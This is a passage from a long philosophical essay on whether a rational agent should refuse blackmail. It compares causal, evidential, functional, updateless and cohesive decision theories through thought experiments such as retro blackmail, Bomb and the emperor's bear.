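where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon stands for conditional probability in the evidential version of the theory and for causal effect in the causal version. This is nearly the updateless rule, with strategies in place of policies. An agent that gets a blackmail letter out of the blue can refuse, and its refusal is rational, without any earlier resolution.

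Whether the agent pays can depend on what "initial" means. If P₀ is the first set of beliefs the agent ever had, an agent created with the letter already in its hands would start out certain of the threat and would pay. Meacham finds this reading arbitrary and prefers to take P₀ as the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. With those probabilities, the same agent could refuse.

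Meacham uses his theory, cohesive decision theory, to answer Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of standard decision theory. In the same spirit as their defence, a defender of causal decision theory could argue that the agent pays the blackmailer only because it has no bank block to stop the payment. Meacham replies that adding a block changes the problem. He would accept the excuse if no theory could do better without a block. But an agent that followed cohesive decision theory would have kept its $1,000 without one, provided the blackmailer could forecast its strategy.

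The theory has a weakness that sophisticated choice avoids, and Meacham acknowledges it. It values each strategy on the assumption that the agent will follow it to the end. Under the theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she believes she will drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. An agent facing blackmail could make the same mistake, since the best strategy is to save the price of the bank block and refuse without it. An agent that is likely to lose its nerve would save the money and then pay, and a blackmailer who predicts this would send the letter. A sophisticated agent that expected to lose its nerve would have bought the block.

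FDT and UDT also let an agent refuse extortion without having resolved to beforehand. Nothing strictly binds an updateless agent. It makes a new decision when the threat arrives, and the policy governs that decision because the agent judges acts by the policies they belong to. Yudkowsky and Soares call the refusal rational without qualification. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that they judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

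| Account | Preparation before the letter | Refusing after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| External device | Install it | Not a choice; installing it was rational |
| Parfit's drug | Take it before the forecast | Irrational, but rational to cause |
| Constrained maximization | Acquire the disposition | Rational |
| "Assure and Threaten" | Adopt the plan | Irrational if the letter came by mistake |
| Sophisticated choice | None that helps without a device | Irrational; the agent pays |
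| Resolute choice | Adopt the plan | Rational |
| Cohesive decision theory | None | Rational |
| FDT and UDT | None | Rational |

### Reflective stability

If nothing binds an updateless agent, it might in principle drop its theory when the extortion letter arrives, but defenders reply that it would not want to. A decision theory is *reflectively stable* if its followers would not choose to replace it. The idea goes back at least to Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, and called a theory *self-recommending* if it selects itself.

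Meacham defines a theory as self-recommending, for a given set of beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. He considers only agents that expect to update properly, keep the same desires and go on following the theory. Without those limits, every theory would fail for uninteresting reasons. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will soon forget it, would rather follow a rule of always betting on heads than any sensible theory.

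CDT fails the test in mechanical blackmail. Before the forecast, a CDT agent ranks a strategy of refusing above a strategy of paying, yet it will pay. CDT can also fail when nobody makes a forecast. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each half as big as the last. The whole apple is worth one unit to her, but she loses ten if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT she takes them all and ends up nine units down. She would have done much better by following a rule to stop after 100 pieces.

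Soares and Fallenstein trace CDT's instability to when the agent works out what its acts would cause. In their example, someone will copy an agent and set it against its copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change would carry over to the copy. After the copying, it would have the same preferences but refuse the same rewrite, because changing itself would no longer change the copy.

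A CDT agent that could rewrite itself completely would therefore adopt the rule of doing whatever would have been best given the causal relations at the time of the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT* uses its title as a nickname for this successor. The successor would refuse any blackmailer who makes her forecast after the rewrite.

Reflective stability is a good reason to prefer a theory beforehand, but it depends on which problems the agent expects to face. Schwarz gives the case of *Newcomb's Revenge*. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she detected that the agent *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone sensible takes both boxes here. People who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would take two leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude this case as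 unfair because the payout depends on behaviour in a different problem, but Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than the original.

The case for choosing a decision theory in advance is stronger for blackmail than for Newcomb's problem. Extortionists have an obvious motive to seek out people who will pay, while it is hard to see why anybody would hand out fortunes for a willingness to be blackmailed. An agent choosing its theory in advance can reasonably expect to meet more extortionists than such benefactors, but its choice still depends on that forecast about the world. A CDT agent that already holds the letter would not switch to a theory that told it to refuse, so the instability gives that agent no reason of its own to refuse.

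### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised the *retro blackmail* problem to show that the starting theory matters even for an intelligent agent that can modify itself, because a CDT agent would leave one of its own defects in place.

As in the stock-market case, a researcher demands $100 million and threatens to deploy a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. This time he has a copy of the agent's *original* source code, and he predicts what the agent will do by reasoning about what an instance of that code would do. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and accounts for it in his prediction.

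The agent should obviously take the chance. The researcher would then work out from the original code that this is the kind of agent that modifies itself, and he would leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent doesn't see it that way. The researcher's copy is already out of its hands, so it treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. Let *c* be the probability that the copied code would decline the modification, which would lead the researcher to deploy the virus. In millions of dollars, the agent compares:

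- Modify itself: −150 × *c*
- Stay as it is: −100 × *c*

Modifying itself looks worse whenever *c* is above zero. Since the agent is about to decline, it has good reason to think that a copy of its code would decline too, which puts *c* close to one. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent might then pay $49 million to *avoid* being modified.

Choosing by policy doesn't solve the problem if the agent still evaluates policies by their causal effects. Let *d* be the prior probability that the researcher deploys the virus. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100 million × *d*, and refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × *d*. No policy adopted after the agent came into existence can causally change *d*, because the researcher is reasoning about code that predates the agent. An updateless CDT agent therefore pays. Meacham had noticed the same limit in a version of Newcomb's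 problem where the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes there and gets only $1,000.

The agent needs to treat its own choice and the copy's as a single choice. An FDT agent does so because both come from the same function. If it modifies itself, the copy does too, and nobody deploys the virus. An updateless EDT agent reaches the same result because its own policy is strong evidence of the copy's. The programmer could also have prevented the loss causally, by writing an agent that refuses.

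An agent that becomes updateless late, because of what the change will cause, protects itself only against forecasts that the change can still affect. Someone who kept a copy of its earlier code can extort money from it indefinitely. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system they are building.

### Refusal as commitment instead of decision

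In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which had appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum by July 2026, Elias Schmied proposes keeping FDT's advice but giving up the claim that FDT belongs to decision theory. In Schmied's introductory example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the target pays $100, and would not have made the threat without expecting payment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have precommitted to refusing. Schmied therefore suggests that people make one general commitment now, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.

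Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer, and pays the rescuer after being driven out of the desert. Schmied doesn't ask that person to believe that refusing is rational or that it affects the past. On this view, decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Refusing after the letter arrives is then like the behaviour of Parfit's man on the drug, except that a sense of loyalty to one's past self replaces the drug. Schmied considers Meacham's theory the most similar academic theory, but finds it harder to accept because it calls such acts rational.

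Wei Dai objected to this concession in the LessWrong discussion of Schmied's essay. He thinks getting the meaning of "rational" right is more important than making the advice palatable. He doesn't want to grant that people should force themselves to be irrational when there may be a better account on which they simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that one could equally say rationality has two sides. The essay offers the commitment view as common ground for people who disagree about the rest. Schmied doesn't personally hold it, and expects any full defence of FDT's advice to run into metaphysics.

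Whether anyone can make such a commitment depends partly on psychology. Schmied compares it to deciding at night to get up early. For some threats, a fairly weak resolve would be enough. The mechanical blackmailer loses money on average unless the target pays more than 99.9% of the time. If she cares about her average return and can't foresee when the resolve will fail, a resolve that holds one time in a hundred deters her. Alice loses little by carrying out her threat, so Bob's resolve would have to hold in at least two cases out of three to deter her.

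### Whether resolving now reaches earlier causes

Schmied presents the great commitment as good by definition, but whether it is good depends on which threats it covers. A person who commits today can causally influence the forecasts blackmailers make later, but not those they have already made. By causal reasoning, extending the commitment to threats based on earlier forecasts can therefore only make the person worse off, as the retro blackmail case shows. A CDT agent persuaded by the essay should therefore commit to refusing only blackmailers whose forecasts come after the commitment. This policy is known as Son of CDT, and it differs from what FDT recommends.

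Schmied answers that the difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough to tell a person who will make the great commitment from one who will adopt FDT. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for committing. If forecasters are that crude, many of them won't notice a silent resolution, so it won't deter them.

Whether an agent has reason to resolve to refuse blackmail depends on how the blackmailer made her forecast. If she judges the agent after it resolves and can tell that it has, the resolution causes her to stay away, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents all have reason to make it. She may instead have judged the agent earlier, by a method good enough to foresee the resolution, as the researcher does with the original code. The resolution is then correlated with her staying away but doesn't cause it. In that case FDT agents have reason to resolve,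 as do EDT agents that don't yet know what she did, but CDT agents have no reason to.

The blackmailer may also have made her forecast earlier, using a method that missed a change in the agent. For example, she may have relied on how it responded to demands in previous years, when it became updateless only last month, after a chance conversation. She will send the letter whatever the agent has resolved since. Under FDT, her forecast doesn't depend on the agent's present decision function, so the agent should pay her, just as it should pay a blackmailer who doesn't forecast at all.

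An agent that can't tell whether a letter is based on an old forecast has to consider how common such letters are. Blackmailers who rely on its old record count as indiscriminate, so the same limits apply. If all the others forecast its present policy perfectly, refusing is better only if those who rely on the old record make up less than 0.1% of blackmailers in mechanical blackmail, or less than two thirds with the stock-market stakes. For an agent that often paid in the past and only recently began refusing, the share might well be above 0.1%. That agent has more reason to pay than one that has always refused, even if both now follow the same theory.

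The timing matters most for someone who first hears the argument after the letter has arrived. Schmied urges readers to commit as soon as possible, before they are in such a situation, because committing then leads to better outcomes. Once the letter has arrived, committing to refuse would only bring on the $1,000,000 loss. Commitment theory therefore explains why someone who committed earlier refuses, but gives a latecomer no reason to refuse. Under UDT, the latecomer should refuse too, provided the blackmailer's forecast depended on how the latecomer would respond. The same holds under cohesive decision theory if the initial probabilities predate all evidence.

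## Regret and the charge that refusing is irrational

Critics find it plainly irrational for an agent to refuse once it has the letter. They can accept that refusers receive fewer threats, but they object that this agent has already received one, knows it can avoid a disaster by accepting a small loss, and chooses the disaster.

### The $1 demand

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she asks for hush money and Donald exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both suffer, so he would do better to pay. Stormy knows this, so she has a reason to blackmail him. If she knew that Donald was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists have traditionally concluded that it is sometimes better to be irrational, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing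 is rational.

Schwarz then considers a smaller demand, where a person will be ruined unless they pay a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people respond, but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have received the demand, but he considers that irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

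The low price makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes refusing harder to justify under FDT. If the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive threats less than a millionth as often as payers do. At the 0.09% error rate that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a policy of refusing would cost $900 in expectation and save $1, so an FDT agent would pay. Schwarz's verdict on this case differs from FDT's only if the blackmailer almost never makes a mistake.

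Where they disagree, Schwarz admits that he can't prove his judgment from neutral premises. He relies on a distinction between being an agent who does well and choosing well. A disposition to refuse may be worth having, and an engineer might build it into an agent. But once Donald has received the demand, he is choosing between a small payment and ruin, and Schwarz holds that how a situation came about generally doesn't affect which choice is right in it.

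### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a higher-stakes case called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

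CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, which contains the bomb. It reasons that if its decision function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken the left box too, so there would be no bomb and it would save $100.

Nobody in Bomb makes a threat, but paying for the right box resembles paying a blackmailer, and taking the left one resembles refusing. Taking the left box also cannot deter anyone later, because nobody is left to deter.

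MacAskill uses it to defend a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent knows what state the world is in and what each act would lead to, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and there is none here. An agent that refuses a mechanical blackmailer's letter violates the principle as well, because it knows that only payment will stop the program. One could object that nobody is completely certain of anything. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

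*The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* defends FDT's answer in Bomb by calculating that a policy of taking the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If ten billion people followed that policy, they would save a trillion dollars between them, and the chance that even one would burn is about one in 100 trillion. The argument also works with a much less accurate predictor. By the same calculation, an agent that values its life at $10 million should take the left box whenever the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases.

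Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the original description doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the agent can adopt a policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The simulation then takes the left box, and a real agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake and pays $100 to take the right box. UDT recommends this policy too, so there is no conflict. UDT recommends taking the box with the bomb only if the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb, and Schmied restates the case so that the predictor did.

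Abram Demski, also commenting on the essay, objects to judging a theory by this one outcome. Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and should judge a theory by how its followers do across all the ways things could have gone. Someone who takes the left box and complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favor and complains after losing. Buying insurance also looks foolish if it is judged only by the outcome and the house doesn't burn down.

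This is a good reply to anyone who infers from one bad outcome that the policy was bad. But the gambler has already lost the stake, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the right box. A gambler who could withdraw a losing bet after seeing the dice would be foolish not to. Insurance differs from Bomb too, because a homeowner buys it before knowing whether there will be a fire. A closer comparison would be an insurer that collects its premiums in December, only from people whose houses are still standing, and covers only those it predicts would pay. Whether a homeowner should pay then is the same question as in counterfactual mugging. So the insurance comparison supports adopting the policy, but it gives an agent that can still avoid the loss no new reason to accept it.

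### What each theory holds fixed

Causal decision theorists often appeal to *dominance*. One act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, with the rest of the world held constant. Once the letter has arrived, paying seems to dominate refusing, because payment prevents publication whatever the blackmailer predicted.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that decision theories differ in what they hold constant. A CDT agent holds the forecast constant, while an FDT agent holds constant how the forecast depends on its decision function. FDT therefore favors refusing a perfect blackmailer. Each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test.

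Guaranteed Payoffs is open to the same reply, though less obviously. To know what each act would bring, an agent has to know what would happen if it did something it isn't going to do. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics who raise objections such as Bomb neglect the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. If the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, the agent shouldn't treat the bomb as fixed when it imagines taking the left box.

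That is hard to accept when the agent is looking at the bomb. Schwarz makes the point with a version of transparent Newcomb in which the second box is visibly empty. Asked what would happen if the agent took only that box, an English speaker would naturally answer that the agent would get an empty box. Schwarz allows that, with a very reliable predictor, the question can also be read in a way that makes "it would get a million" true, but the ordinary reading is still available.

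Blackmail raises a further difficulty. An FDT agent values refusal highly because it imagines that no letter comes, but without a letter it has nothing to refuse. The imagined scenario therefore can't be what would happen if the agent refused. Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent *acted* differently, and speak only of what would happen if FDT's *output* were different. This would make the theory clearer, but they would also be conceding that "What will happen if I refuse now?" has its ordinary answer, which is that the agent will lose $1,000,000.

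### Three kinds of regret

Yudkowsky and Soares say in their conclusion that FDT agents "avoid making decisions they will immediately regret". Earlier they admit that an FDT agent chooses the best hypothetical even if that means doing badly in the world it observes. Whether these statements are compatible depends on what the agent regrets.

An agent that pays may wish it had been the kind that refuses, since the blackmailer would then probably have left it alone. It regrets the kind of agent it was, but it doesn't regret the payment itself and would pay again if it had to choose after receiving the same letter.

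An agent that refuses blackmail may wish to pay while there is still time. It may also regret having a policy of refusing. It can have one regret without the other. For example, an agent might be glad of a policy that has kept blackmailers away for years and still want to make an exception for the blackmail letter it has just received. MacAskill would approve of that combination, but a blackmailer who could foresee the exception would send the letter.

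| Regret | Perfect blackmailer | Blackmailer who threatens 0.09% of refusers by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The payer wishes it had been a refuser | Yes, refusing would have saved $1,000 | Yes on average, by $100 |
| The refuser wishes to pay now | Never arises, since no letter comes | Paying would save $999,000 |
| The refuser regrets having the policy | No | Only if it gets a letter |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter would want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. They say it would not, because it imagines that an algorithm that switched in order to pay would attract more blackmail and lose money overall. This is true on average across everything that might have happened, but it is much less convincing for an agent that received the letter by mistake.

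Suppose that agent refuses, and then uses FDT's own method to ask what would have happened if its decision function had returned "pay". The blackmailer in the example threatens every payer, so she would still have sent the letter. The only difference is that her expectation of payment, which came from her tendency to misjudge this agent, would have been correct. The agent would have lost $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. So even in FDT's hypothetical, where the forecast can vary, an agent that takes the mistake as given would have done far better to pay.

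An agent that has just refused a letter from a blackmailer who misjudged it has, by what it now knows, made the sort of decision that people immediately regret. It can escape this conclusion only by averaging in the cases where the blackmailer judged it correctly, although it knows that this isn't one of them. The claim about regret is therefore right for a perfect blackmailer, but for a fallible one it is right only if the agent measures regret by its prior.

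Regret alone doesn't prove that a choice was irrational, since people also regret losing good bets. An agent that refuses extortion can defend its policy as a good bet that lost. It is harder to defend the refusal itself this way, because the agent already knew the result when it refused.

The payer's regret doesn't show that paying is irrational, either. A rational person who missed out on a prize for irrational people might well wish they had been irrational. Defenders of CDT explain the payer's regret this way, and defenders of FDT answer that a blackmailer cares only whether her targets pay, not how they reason.

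### Whether success measures rationality

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They add that it would be strange if people had to hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones to keep them from adopting the "correct" theory and doing worse.

Schwarz replies that the result depends on which agents one compares. Payers do far better than refusers among agents holding a blackmail letter, but refusers may do better among all agents because they receive fewer letters. He thinks it makes sense to count the letters avoided when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. To judge which decision theory is right, though, he prefers to ask which one gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that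 measure, selfish CDT agents generally win. He acknowledges that he can't prove his test is better.

MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be recommending a procedure when they praise the lifetime results of FDT agents. The best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that their daughter followed something else. For a human brain, the best procedure would probably be a collection of rough rules that looks like none of these theories.

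MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to acts and characters separately. The right sort of person to be might be one who refuses blackmail, even though the right act after being blackmailed is to pay. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" for this, since the disposition is rational and the act isn't. His view gives sensible advice to engineers and parents, but it is less useful to the person they produce, who will act wrongly by CDT's standard when refusing to pay.

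Demski makes the claim about success precise by saying that UDT gets the most expected utility according to its own prior. MacAskill objects that by this standard people should sometimes ignore what they have learned. Suppose someone initially expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and finds that they prefer hummus. According to their prior, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answers that the best *policy* according to the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which here is hummus. This answers the example and shows that an updateless agent can use evidence. But if success means value according to the prior, UDT wins by definition, just as CDT wins if success means causal expected value.

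Demski sees an asymmetry here because FDT is reflectively stable, while CDT and EDT are not. But that doesn't give a CDT agent who has already received the letter a reason to refuse.

Some defenders would rather drop the question of what counts as rational. In the exchange in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, one side insists that decision theory is about what is rational, not what kind of agent to be. The other suggests giving up the word "rational" and asking what effects one is trying to bring about. This advice is useful to someone designing an agent, who can compare the results of different designs. But someone who has already received an extortion letter can follow the same advice by paying, because they are trying to avoid losing $1,000,000 and paying will achieve that.

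### Paying for what one already has

Schwarz also tests the appeal to success with a case called *Procreation*. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

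*The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* calls this problem unfair because it puts only FDT agents at a disadvantage. If each father followed the same theory as his child, CDT agents would never be born, while FDT agents would exist and be miserable. The revised case is more even-handed, and it shows that the original result depends on the father's theory. But comparing the theories this way depends partly on how many followers of each exist. The man in Schwarz's case already exists, and he can be certain of that before he decides.

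A critic on LessWrong posed a similar case in 2026. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those she predicts would cut off one of their legs thirty years later for no further benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, a person who has woken up should cut off the leg. The critic finds this as absurd as taking the bomb, but this person has at least gained thirty years of life from the policy of giving up the leg. Their position is much like that of the man whom the driver rescued from the desert. The agent in Bomb and an agent that refuses a mistaken letter gain nothing from their policies. Someone could reasonably give up the leg because they feel they owe it, and still not take the bomb.

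Schwarz doubts that agents need FDT to discourage blackmailers. If Donald is proud enough that he would rather both he and Stormy suffer than pay her, refusing is rational for him under CDT. Evolution might have given people such feelings because they discourage blackmail. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak would rarely face blackmail. Schwarz would rather build an agent like that, provided it also cares about others, than an FDT agent.

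Defenders object that this changes what Donald wants instead of telling him what to do, given what he wants. The objection is fair if the question is how to choose in a fixed problem, but Schwarz is asking how to design an agent, including what it wants. Pride is simpler to build into an agent than FDT, but it makes the agent refuse whether or not refusing deters the threat. To refuse in mechanical blackmail, an agent would have to value its pride at more than $999,000, and it would then refuse indiscriminate blackmailers as well. In the population where 1% of blackmailers are indiscriminate, it would lose about $10,900 on average, while an FDT agent would pay and lose $1,000.

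### The emperor and the bear

In another case from online discussions of FDT, refusal is fatal. An emperor keeps a bear that hunts captives in a forest for his entertainment. A captive who runs and dodges has a 25% chance of tiring the bear and escaping. Captives who don't run spoil the bear's training, so the emperor would rather free them. One captive therefore shouts that he will stand still and bare his throat if the bear comes. The emperor, who can read people's intentions from their faces with 99% accuracy, studies him through a spyglass. He replies that the captive won't do it, but that he would have freed him if it had been true, and orders his men to open the cage.

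This case resembles extortion but isn't strictly extortion, because the emperor demands nothing. He releases the bear only if he expects a chase, just as the blackmailer starts her program only if she expects to be paid. Running gives him the chase he wants, so it corresponds to paying, and standing still corresponds to refusing.

Suppose the emperor is equally accurate about captives who would run and captives who would stand. Before he looks through the spyglass, the captive's chances of surviving are:

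- With a policy of running: 0.99 × 25% + 0.01 × 100% = 25.75%
- With a policy of standing still: 99%

Standing still remains the better policy as long as the emperor misreads fewer than three captives in seven, or about 43%. The corresponding limit in mechanical blackmail is about 0.1%, so standing still in front of the bear is much easier to justify by the updateless calculation than refusing to pay the blackmailer. Once the cage is open, however, the captive has a 25% chance of surviving if he runs and no chance if he stands still.

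Those who would run say that the captive has to choose based on the situation he is actually in. The emperor has not freed him, and nothing the captive does now can change that. An agent that loses money by refusing might hope to gain from its policy later, but this captive can't, because refusing would kill him.

Those who would stand still reply that the critics wrongly assume the captive's choice can't explain the open cage because the cage was opened first. The emperor opened it because the captive would run. A captive who would have stood still would almost certainly have gone free, so they argue that running amounts to choosing to have the bear released. They add that a person who will do anything to stay alive is easy to exploit.

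The point about explanation holds for captives who run, but not for the captive who takes the advice. If he stands still, the emperor misread him, and the cage is open because of that mistake. His standing still doesn't explain the cage's opening and would not have prevented it. The defence therefore has to rely on the 99% of similar captives who went free, and he has to die for a policy that worked for them.

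FDT's recommendation also depends on what the emperor sees in the captive's face. MacAskill points out that people can predict a choice without representing the reasoning behind it. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where somebody was from. Her forecast would not depend on the person's decision function, so under FDT it would be merely correlated with the choice, and the person should take both boxes. FDT likewise recommends running if the emperor looks for signs of fear, which frightened captives show whatever they would decide, but standing if he detects an intention that the captive formed by working out what to do.

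Most real forecasts would draw on both. Demski suggests that even a person's nationality might be partly connected to how they reason, for instance if a tenth of Scots had grown up with a fairy tale that shaped their choice. An FDT agent should then give the connection some weight, but perhaps not enough to change what it does. MacAskill finds it implausible that a slight change in how a predictor works could change which choice is rational. Demski replies that any theory's advice can switch when two options are almost equally good.

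Demski is right that a switch in advice is not in itself a defect. But where CDT or EDT switches its advice, the options are nearly equal given what the agent knows. In the bear case, they are nearly equal only under the prior. A small difference in how the emperor reads faces could move an FDT agent from running, with a one in four chance of living, to standing still and certain death.

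## What the agent may learn from seeing the threat

When the emperor opens the cage, a captive who meant to stand still learns something. Either the emperor has misread him, or the captive is about to run after all. A blackmail letter is similar news for an agent that has always intended to refuse. The blackmailer in the original case never errs and threatens only agents that will pay, so a refuser with a letter in its hands must give up something it believed. It has four candidates:

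- The blackmailer forecasts well but misjudged this agent.
- She doesn't forecast at all and threatens everybody.
- There is no real letter, and the agent is part of a simulation that she is running to see how it would respond.
- The agent isn't a refuser. It will pay as the deadline approaches, and she foresaw that.

If the predictor is truly infallible, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent that gets her letter *should* pay, since it certainly will. But the question makes sense again as soon as the agent allows any chance that she is fallible.

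### What a refuser should believe

Take the earlier population, in which 1% of blackmailers are indiscriminate and the rest threaten every payer and, by mistake, 0.09% of refusers. Suppose a million such blackmailers each consider a refuser. The 10,000 indiscriminate ones all send letters. Of the 990,000 forecasters, 891 send one by mistake. A refuser that receives a letter should therefore believe that its sender is indiscriminate with probability

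10,000 / 10,891 ≈ 92%.

A payer learns nothing about the sender from its letter. Everyone threatens payers, so it should still put 1% on an indiscriminate one.

The letter can also be evidence about the agent's character. Suppose the agent was 99% sure beforehand that it would refuse. Its chance of getting a letter was about 1.1% if it is a refuser and 100% if it is a payer. After getting the letter, it should assign about a 48% probability to being a payer. This belief is sensible, but it is a bad reason to pay, because if the agent pays whenever it takes a letter as proof that it will pay, blackmailers can get money out of it just by writing.

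With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, an updateless agent pays in this population anyway, because 1% is far too many indiscriminate blackmailers. The stock-market case, with its $100 million demand, is more instructive because refusing is still by far the cheaper policy. When the virus arrives, the agent is 92% confident that the researcher would have attacked anyone, and it believes that otherwise he made a mistake. It still refuses, because the calculation that favored refusing already included all such attacks, and seeing one doesn't reveal an error in it.

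If an agent that refuses extortion makes an exception for anyone its policy failed to deter, it will pay every time, because every threat a refuser receives comes from such a person. Forecasters can foresee this, so the agent again loses $100 million. A narrower exception, for threateners who are *probably* indiscriminate, is unstable. If the agent refuses, a threat is 92% likely to come from an indiscriminate sender, so it should pay. If it pays, that probability falls to 1%, so it should refuse.

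### Whether the agent might be the forecast

People who don't want to give up updating sometimes hope that the third explanation will still lead the agent to refuse. Cooper and colleagues showed that a CDT agent that may be the simulation can refuse a perfect predictor, though it may also pay. It can refuse because refusing in the simulation keeps the predictor from sending a real letter.

If the blackmailer instead errs with 0.09% of refusers, refusers see 10,000 simulated letters for every nine real ones, so a refuser who sees a letter should be almost certain that it is in the simulation. Whether that is enough to make refusing worthwhile depends on how the agent reasons about its copies.

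An EDT agent treats its own refusal as evidence that its copy refuses too. It needs to know how likely the blackmailer is to misjudge it. On one view, the letter is no evidence about this, because a simulated letter appears whether or not she errs. The chance of an error then stays at 0.09%. On another view, the agent should favor possibilities that contain more observers in its position. If she errs, two agents see a letter, one simulated and one real. If she doesn't, only the simulated one does. This roughly doubles the chance the agent should assign to an error.

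| How the EDT agent treats the letter | Chance that she misjudges a refuser | Expected loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly real | 100% | $1,000,000 | Pays $1,000 |
| It may be simulated, and the number of observers is irrelevant | 0.09% | $900 | Refuses |
| It may be simulated, and more observers means more likely | 0.18% | about $1,800 | Pays $1,000 |

Only the middle row matches the updateless calculation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) defends the kind of reasoning in the last row, known as *anthropic updating*. Critics object that an EDT agent that reasons this way counts its copies twice, once in its probabilities and again when it considers what its choice influences. In this example, the double counting halves the error rate at which the agent stops refusing, from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

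A CDT agent treats its copy's act as fixed, which leads to a stranger result. If it expects to refuse, it thinks that paying in the simulation would make the blackmailer send a real letter, which its real self would then refuse at a cost of $1,000,000. So it keeps refusing even if the blackmailer threatens 10% of refusers by mistake, even though a policy of refusing then costs $100,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000.

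The argument also requires that the agent be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation. An agent that could tell would refuse in the simulation and pay in reality, so no forecaster would threaten it. This gives the blackmailer a strong reason to make the simulation convincing. But many forecasters don't use simulations. If the blackmailer bases her prediction on the agent's past behaviour or its face, the agent that receives the letter is the real one.

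*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests a more radical assumption, that "you might just be inside the abstract computation" that the forecaster reasons about. The paper holds that most people would agree that FDT makes sense if this were true, and could then argue about whether it is. The assumption would extend the argument to forecasters who work out what the agent's algorithm returns without running a lifelike copy, but it is a strong assumption to accept as a reason for not paying $1,000. So uncertainty about being simulated can lead an updateful agent to refuse, but only some blackmailers create that uncertainty, and even then the agent may pay.

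### Learning without updating

An updateless agent that ignored everything it learned would be helpless. In a 2024 online essay, Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked with Demski on these theories, described updateless agents as scared of learning more because others might exploit how they use the information. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize the theory in this description. He wrote that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, because knowing more can't make it act against its earlier plans.

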